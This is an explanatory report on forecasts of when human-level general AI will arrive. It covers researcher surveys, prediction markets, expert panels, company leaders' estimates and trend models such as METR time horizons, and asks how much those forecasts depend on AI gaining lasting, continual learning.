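# Timelines to human-level general AI and how far they depend on new forms of memory and learning

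## What human-level general AI means and how today's models learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at virtually all cognitive work, from proving theorems to running an office to learning an unfamiliar trade. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters use "AGI" to mean quite different achievements, and partly because they disagree about whether current methods lack some ability that scaling them up will not supply. Critics most often point to lasting learning, which means retaining what one has experienced and getting better at a job by doing it.

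That complaint seems at odds with what AI did in November 2026. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, which he had worked out with the company's language model, Claude. The first version ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. By 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent checks, and Inc. Russia reported that all the main ones succeeded. The same month Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI from the Wharton business school, described asking Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model, to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year. According to One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the model screened 22 ideas and chose a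 service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects are coming up. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to fill the first issues. It also worked out from the code of two apps how to control a small keyboard that seems to have no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. Work like this could easily take a skilled person days.

Richard Sutton, who helped found the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, objects in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that a language model does not learn at all while it runs, however many people talk to it. He finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from such a model. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the journalist Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". The podcaster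 Dwarkesh Patel calls its absence a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts them with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is more hopeful.

A language model does nearly all its learning before release, so it can have extensive knowledge of mathematics and still retain nothing from its first week of use. How much this gap matters for a forecast depends on what the forecast is about.

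### What forecasters are forecasting

Surveys of AI researchers have used two main targets. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when to expect high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about full automation of labour, when someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In both cases they told respondents to judge feasibility and ignore adoption. The respondents' combined median dates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour, although the two ought to arrive close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

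The same labels can also have different definitions. A RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, sets an older and much lower bar for "high-level machine intelligence" in its chapter on definitions, where the term means systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Its summary also describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording expressly set aside.

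Other definitions compare AI with an individual person. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues require an AI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, leaving out physical skills and specialised professional know-how. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities and proposes a test that very few well-educated adults would pass. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

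The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly uses narrower milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. When the group uses the term "AGI" in its charts, it means a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

All these targets concern what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues separate the date when AI gains an ability from the date when companies use it widely, and from the later date when it shows up in productivity or employment. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

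A single system can reach one target and miss another. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, on ten equally weighted abilities, and it earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A successor with full marks on every ability except memory storage, where it still scored zero, would total 90% and fall short of AGI, which their scheme sets at 100%. It might still be an Automated Coder. A company choosing between this system and its engineers needs the code written, and ordinary software can give the system the project's files again every morning. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests that large file systems and regular retraining might make up for missing continual learning in AI research. His suggestion is a conjecture, but it is enough to show that whether AGI needs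 lasting learning can depend on the target.

Public claims that AGI has arrived rarely define it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition or a test. Mollick did better by first setting a standard (as good as most experts at most intellectual work one can do on a computer) and then judging that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it.

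### Timelines, medians and percentiles

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date T at which a stated milestone arrives. For each year t, the forecaster gives F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. F never falls as t increases, and it need not reach 1, since a forecaster may think the milestone might never arrive. The median is the year at which F reaches 0.5, and the 10th percentile is the year at which it reaches 0.1.

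Few people have a full probability curve in mind, so Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points on one. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give the milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance; the rest gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The researchers fitted a cumulative gamma distribution, which allows a long tail of late dates, to each person's three points and averaged the resulting curves. For high-level machine intelligence, the average curve passed 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 2047 date is the median of the averaged curve, which may differ from the average of the individual medians.

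People tend to quote only the median of a forecast, which leaves out how wide the range is. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures forecasters, put the 10th percentile for the Automated Coder at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th, because there is a limit to how soon the Automated Coder can arrive and no comparable limit to how late. The median year itself is not especially likely, since Lifland put 40% of the probability in the five years before mid-2032, or about 8% a year.

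A median of 2030 leaves half the probability on later dates, but it doesn't show how much later they could be. In the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update, Brendan Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The median of this forecast is somewhat before 2030, yet there is a 20% chance that the Automated Coder will not have arrived by January 2035, which a plan based only on the median would overlook.

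Forecasts also depend on assumptions. The survey respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption. The AI Futures figures from 2026 are based on the assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Without these assumptions, the same people would presumably give later dates.

### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a very large network of simple calculations. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts these weights in stages. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian-language report on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, developers first train a model mainly to predict the next element in a sequence, then refine it for reasoning and following instructions.

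The first stage is pretraining. The developer starts with random weights and an enormous collection of text, cut into words and pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If it assigns probability p to the piece that comes next, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this across the whole collection. The network learns facts and grammar because they help it predict the text, without anyone entering them by hand.

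A pretrained model continues text well but is rather unreliable at answering questions. Developers address this with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as instructions paired with good replies.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a simple check such as whether a program runs. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. The developer has to decide beforehand which skills are worth training.

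Once the model performs well enough, the developer freezes the weights and releases it. After that, the documents users supply and the preferences they ask it to remember do not become part of the model, as Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* explains. The developer usually trains a new version later, but that is a separate project on the company's own computers.

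A released model receives what a user types through its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. To produce each new piece of its reply, the model runs a calculation on its fixed weights and everything in the window, including the conversation so far. A model will often do a job better once the window holds instructions, worked examples or corrections, which can look much like a new colleague learning the work. Researchers call this in-context learning.

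Suppose an accountant tells a model on Monday that one supplier quotes prices before tax. The remark goes into the context window, and the model handles that supplier's invoices correctly for the rest of the session. The remark does not change the model's weights, so when the accountant closes the session and the window empties, the model loses its only copy. In a new session on Tuesday, the model is as likely to get the tax wrong as it was before the accountant told it. Many products reduce this problem by saving notes and placing them in the next session's window, a practice *Prosaic Continual Learning* discusses, but the notes do not change the weights either.

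A model's performance can depend heavily on what stays in its context window. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without written instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up. It scored 99.9% on a set-up that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The model only had to retain its reasoning within a test, which is much easier than learning a job over months.

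### Breakthroughs and scaling

AI can improve because developers do more of what they already do. Genewein's essay, as *Что будет после AGI* reports it, counts bigger models, more training data and more computation per request as scaling, and treats new technical paradigms as a separate path. By Genewein's figures, the effective computing power behind AI grew at least tenfold a year over the past decade. That figure reflects hardware and spending as well as training algorithms, which became three to six times more efficient each year, so developers needed less computation for the same result. Many of these algorithmic gains were clever, but they belong with scaling in a forecast because forecasters can extend the measured rate.

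An architectural breakthrough would be a new mechanism for storing or updating what a system learns, one that gives the system an ability the old design would not gain from more of the same inputs. "Architecture" strictly means the layout of the network, but a new rule for changing the weights would also count here. Making the context window ten times longer, so that the session could run for weeks before the accountant's remark dropped out, is scaling. A program that files the remark and looks it up on Tuesday is engineering with known methods. So is collecting a month of corrections and fine-tuning a new version on them, though further training can damage abilities the model already had. A model might instead take in the remark on Monday, apply it on Tuesday to related cases nobody had mentioned, and continue this way through thousands of corrections, improving at the job without losing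 any earlier skill. If no combination of known methods could produce that at any practical scale, a mechanism that did would be a breakthrough.

The argument depends mostly on the "if", and nobody can check it in advance by running today's methods with a hundred times the computation. In one interview with Big Technology, Hassabis said both that known techniques still had plenty of headroom and that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", along the lines of continual learning, better memory and longer or more efficient context windows. A longer window is hardly a breakthrough in the sense above, while continual learning might well be, so the count of one or two depends on what qualifies as a breakthrough. According to Genewein's essay, researchers have not agreed whether developing the existing architectures will remove the limits on continual learning or whether that will take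 fundamentally new approaches.

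## Forecasts from surveys, forecasters and company leaders

Most published dates for AGI rest on the judgement of people who know the field or have a good record of predicting other things. They weigh the evidence and give a year or a probability. Changing the wording of the question or the people asked can shift the answer by decades. Both effects are easiest to see in a series of surveys whose organisers have asked about almost the same event in several ways.

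### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the third round, in the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. A journal published the results in October 2025, so the answers are two years older than the publication date.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The median for full automation of labour also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Respondents were probably reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which both came out shortly before the 2023 survey. The organisers had also widened the survey from two venues to six, but they saw no notable effect on opinion from this change.

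The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is harder to explain. If occupations are bundles of tasks, full automation should be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence by any given year. Yet the respondents' combined forecast reaches 10% for full automation in 2037, ten years after it does so for high-level machine intelligence, and the gap grows to 69 years at the 50% mark. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the first survey, whose 352 respondents put full automation 122 years away, compared with a median of about 45 years for high-level machine intelligence.

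Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but the two sets of questions differed in more than the definition. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may have made them more cautious. Respondents may also have considered physical work when asked about occupations but overlooked it when asked about tasks. Or they may have allowed time for employers to adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. The category they named most often as among the last to go was computer and mathematical work, which now looks like a poor forecast.

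The answer format also affected the forecasts. Respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Both groups were given the same definition of the event, and respondents were randomly assigned to a format. The researchers did not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and the 2047 median is a blend of roughly 2040 and 2057.

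*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that turning survey answers into one date requires judgement calls, both in fitting a curve to each response and in combining the curves. If half the respondents were nearly sure of the 2030s and the other half nearly sure of the 2090s, the average of their curves would reach about 50% by 2040 and stay there for fifty years. A handful of answers would then decide whether the published median was 2040 or 2090. Real answers overlap far more than this, but the median alone still may not show that respondents are divided.

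AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, the medians had moved to 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. They think the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues used to find respondents. Those researchers are also the first to see new models. The answers were more than 18 months old on publication, so they don't reflect AI developments in 2025 or 2026.

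A survey's definition of human-level AI can also leave out the disputed ability to learn from experience over months. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey that defined human-level machine intelligence as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An AI that failed at every task requiring months of accumulated experience could still meet this definition if those tasks made up less than a tenth of the total.

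### Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

The forecasting platform Metaculus combines its users' predictions and scores the users once the outcome is clear. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. Both respond to news much faster than an annual survey.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. An aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold, another prediction site, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 when *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cited it in December 2025. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* reports that in January 2026 traders on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and traders on Polymarket gave AGI by 2027 a 9% chance.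 That article misstates the median of the 2023 survey, so its market prices may also be unreliable.

These figures are not directly comparable with the survey medians because the questions differ. A forecasting platform needs conditions that somebody can check in order to settle its questions, and "matches people across virtually all cognitive work" is too broad to check. Sarma and colleagues note that checkable targets are narrower and so easier to hit, which probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates. Some Metaculus criteria are still demanding because they include robotics. But a condition that a judge can check in a few days is unlikely to test whether a system gets better at a job over six months.

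Markets also have a problem with distant dates, because a trader's money stays tied up until the question resolves. Suppose a trader is certain in 2026 that AGI will not arrive by 2040, and a contract that it will trades at 40 cents and pays no interest. Betting against it costs 60 cents and returns $1 in 2040, but the same 60 cents in a savings account at 4% would grow to about $1.04. The trader does better by staying out, so the price stays too high. Sarma and colleagues also warn that a wealthy participant can easily move the price in a thinly traded market, and that people with a stake in AI companies may want to.

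Forecasting skill exists, but the best evidence for it covers short periods. Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues studied superforecasters, the people with the best records on questions about events such as elections and wars. They found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how much worse they do on other kinds. The arrival of AGI is far from a traditional question, because it lies years ahead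 and there is no earlier case to study.

### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) partly to see whether the same people change their minds, which a one-off survey cannot show. LEAP uses monthly surveys to track what experts and the public believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a round from April and May 2026 in which the organisers asked specifically about timelines for rapid progress.

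In the panel's first published results, the average expert put a 23% chance on rapid progress by 2030, according to *Introducing LEAP*. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. The experts gave 28% to a slow scenario in which AI remains a useful assistant. A reader who checked the full report objected that the summary seriously misreports the responses to this question, so the 23% may not be a straightforward probability. The rapid scenario is also hard to score because it combines several achievements, and AI could reach the software engineering one years before it writes prize-worthy novels.

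Different groups of experts also give different answers. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues presented three scenarios for 2030 to 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that superforecasters leaned towards slower progress than the AI specialists or the public. People within each group also disagreed widely. More discussion might not narrow these disagreements much. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI after months of structured debate.

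### What company leaders say

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has probably given the most detailed public estimate of any company leader. He distinguishes "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as devising a new scientific theory. In December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

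For fifteen years, Legg has barely changed his forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is unusual in this field. In *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 traces the forecast to a blog post from late 2011, when he was reasoning from exponential growth in computing power and data. He repeated it in October 2023, and in September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

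Legg also proposes a test, which makes his estimate more useful than most. A system would have to pass a broad set of typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it would have to spend months looking for weak points and find none. A system that retains nothing from one week to the next would struggle to pass, because remembering last month's work is a typical human task. If Legg applies the test strictly, his 50% estimate implies at least an even chance that somebody solves the memory problem, or finds an adequate substitute, by 2028.

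Company leaders have reasons to name early dates, because they need investors and recruits, and some want governments to pay attention. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis shortened his estimate from 5–10 years to 2–3 within a year, and that he has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then, when that date was no longer tenable, by 2026. But company leaders also know what their unreleased models can do, and most survey respondents don't. The leaders' incentives don't establish whether their dates are wrong, but comparing their shorter-range predictions with what happened can show how far off those were.

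### How recent forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

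Some forecasts were far too low. In August 2025 Todd joined the LEAP panel and predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. Most forecasters expected a lower score. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again more than most, but AI scored 53% a year before that date. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached that level in April.

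Forecasts seem to have been furthest off on famous mathematical problems. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd, writing in October 2026, reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. The LEAP experts had been more open to the possibility but were divided. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave an 81% chance of such a solution by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030, which is a much easier task (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Todd's own estimate for a solution by December 2027 was 7%.

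Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and because he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, he often forecast something halfway between it and the old trend, but the faster trend continued. Second, he had misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles at a steady rate, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a model can do very badly on a test shortly before it does well. Extending the early scores in a straight line therefore gives forecasts that are too low.

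The record is limited because Todd was scoring himself among others, some of his early numbers were informal, and 18 months is a short period. Most forecasters also made an important correct prediction, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The largest misses were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer, so developers can train a model on enormous numbers of attempts. Nothing Todd scored measures whether a system keeps what it learns on the job. His results are a good reason to suspect that a median of 2042 is too late, but a much weaker reason to expect lasting learning to arrive as far ahead of schedule as theorem-proving did.

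Nobody can yet check whether forecasts of AGI dates are well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and checking this takes many resolved questions. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Even the first resolution may be disputed. In September 2026, Legg called it premature to declare AGI achieved, despite recent claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI.

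Sarma and colleagues also mention a pattern in older predictions, though on limited data: forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked. The AI Impacts medians do not fit this pattern well. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, so the predicted date moved 19 years earlier instead of moving later as time passed. Sarma and colleagues treat the similar shift in surveys, markets and quantitative models as a stronger signal than any one of them alone. That seems right up to a point, but all these forecasters follow the same news and read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

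### What a date leaves out

Two researchers could both answer a survey by giving AGI a 50% chance by 2040, but for different reasons. One thinks present methods will produce AGI after about fourteen more years of growth in computing power. The other thinks present methods will stall until somebody invents a way for a model to learn continuously, and guesses that this could easily take until the late 2030s. If a laboratory demonstrated such a method in 2027, the second researcher might bring the date forward by ten years, while the first might hardly change it. If a much larger model was only slightly better than its predecessor, the first would have more reason to revise the forecast.

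The definitions behind the AI Impacts dates specify what machines must achieve but not how, so respondents' dates don't show which of these two views they hold. Forecasters who explain their reasoning sometimes make their view clear. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI, but he finds those about continual learning and data efficiency (how much a system gains from a given amount of data) especially plausible. He thinks both abilities might be only a few years from human level but says he doesn't know, and a median forecast doesn't show that uncertainty.

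Grace and colleagues came closest to this subject when they asked respondents how much AI progress would have been lost over the previous decade if only half as much of some input had been available. On average, respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and that less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least. However, someone could credit cheap computing with most of the last decade's progress and still believe that the next step needs a new idea. One of the survey's 39 narrower milestones was about learning from little experience. It required an AI system to beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, and respondents gave it at least an even chance of being reached within ten years. This milestone measures how quickly a system learns, but not whether it still has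 the skill a month later.

The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) largely agreed on how AI would automate AI research. They expected it to speed up programming first, then take over parts of a project under human direction, and eventually run whole cycles of research by itself. They differed greatly over when a resulting explosion in AI's abilities would come and how fast it would be.

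## Forecasts from trends and quantitative models

A quantitative forecast of AGI needs something to measure, a rule for projecting it forward, and a threshold at which AGI counts as reached. The forecaster chooses each by judgement, but readers can see the choices, change one and work out how far the date moves. The oldest forecasts of this kind measured computing power and based their threshold on the human brain.

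### Forecasts anchored to the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast when computers would match the brain by estimating how many operations a second the brain performs and projecting how quickly computers were getting faster. If the brain performs B operations a second, computers perform C, and C doubles every d years, they meet after d × log₂(B/C) years. Because of the logarithm, errors in B change the date fairly little. An estimate of B that is a thousand times too low makes the date about ten doublings too early, or fifteen years if computers double in speed every 18 months. Even so, Moravec expected AGI in 2010 when he wrote in 1988, but changed this to 2040 in 1999. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Shane Legg each arrived at the late 2020s in about 2000, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

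A computer as fast as the brain would still need a program, so in a 2020 report Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. She also allowed for better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed. Her median estimate was 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also accounted for the effect of AI on AI research. He estimated that AI able to do every task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) as AI able to do 20% of them. He then simulated how quickly rising investment would close that gap as AI took over more of the research, and the median was three years. With its original settings, his model predicted AGI in 2040. AI Futures reports that newer figures for computing and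 algorithms bring this forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

They also think the brain-anchored forecasts have a surprisingly good record, since Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have held up better than most of their contemporaries' would have. But the method assumes someone will know how to turn enough computation into general intelligence. If lasting learning needs a mechanism nobody has invented, the calculation can't show how many years to add.

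### METR's time horizons

By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from what AI had done, and many used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. It therefore had an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person that long, however long the model itself took.

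METR estimates each model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. The probability of success on a task that takes people time t is roughly 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. On this curve, a model succeeds about one time in eight on tasks ten times longer than its 50% horizon.

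The paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the set of tasks and got a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period, but only 130.8 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. If the faster trend continued from there, the best models would have a horizon of about 60 hours by the end of 2026.

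That last figure is an extrapolation, and it has become harder to check because even the revised set had few tasks that the newest models could not do. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

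It is hard to choose a horizon, such as a month or a year, that would mean human-level ability, partly because a model has different horizons for different kinds of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, although they were growing at similar rates. Passing a test is also a lower standard than doing the job. On SWE-bench, a test made from real software projects, the projects' maintainers would have rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed.

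METR's time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that, unlike a thermometer, no measure of AI ability has units of constant size. If he is right, a straight line on METR's graph doesn't establish that AI ability is improving at a steady rate.

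Daniel Kokotajlo has asked whether full automation of coding would require an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. The two are about ten doublings apart, a factor of 1,200, so at four months per doubling the choice moves the forecast by nearly three and a half years. There may be no finite threshold, because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

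METR's tasks also don't test lasting learning, because they are self-contained and a model starts each one fresh. A model with a one-month horizon could finish twelve month-long projects and be no better at the next one than it was at the first. An employee who had spent a year on those projects would know which parts of the code break and which colleague to ask.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, starts from METR's trend and adds factors that a straight line leaves out. The central one is effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that reaches the same ability with a third of the computation triples effective compute on the same hardware.

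The model projects how many chips and researchers the leading company will have, and how much they will improve its software. It uses the horizon trend to set the level of effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives. As AI approaches that level, it does more of the coding, which speeds up research and therefore software improvement. This feedback is limited because experiments also need chips and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

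Once AI does all the coding, the pace depends more on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A team with enough chips for 100 experiments a month gains little from writing the code for 1,000, but gains a lot from picking experiments that are twice as informative. In the model, taste improves with effective compute until AI matches the best human researcher. The group calls a system at that level a Superhuman AI Researcher, and it makes human AI researchers unnecessary.

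From then on, AI improves the AI that does the research. This feedback loop could accelerate or fade, depending on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median settings, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of his simulations, each doubling took less time instead.

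To produce a timeline, the authors run the model many times, drawing each uncertain number from a range. Some of the numbers come from data, and the authors describe the rest as intuitive guesses. One important guess is the shape of the horizon trend. They mostly assume that each doubling takes less time than the last, because the horizon must eventually become infinite if AI is to beat people at tasks of every length. If the first doubling took four months and each one after it took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. Kokotajlo's settings gave 2029 for the Automated Coder. He got 2034 with a steady exponential, and 2030 when the steady exponential doubled every four months, the recent rate.

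METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a smaller timelines model with deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median forecast for automating more than 99% of AI research and development was late 2032.

The AI Futures forecasters then adjust the model's dates for what they think it omits. In December 2025 Kokotajlo pushed his median for the Automated Coder back a year, to 2030, and Lifland moved his from late 2030 to mid-2032. These dates were much later than the ones behind *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from that April. The biggest reason was that, in the new model, AI speeds up research much less before it fully automates coding.

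In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again, putting Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. Both assumed faster doubling because of METR's revised measurements. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

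### Extrapolating coding uplift

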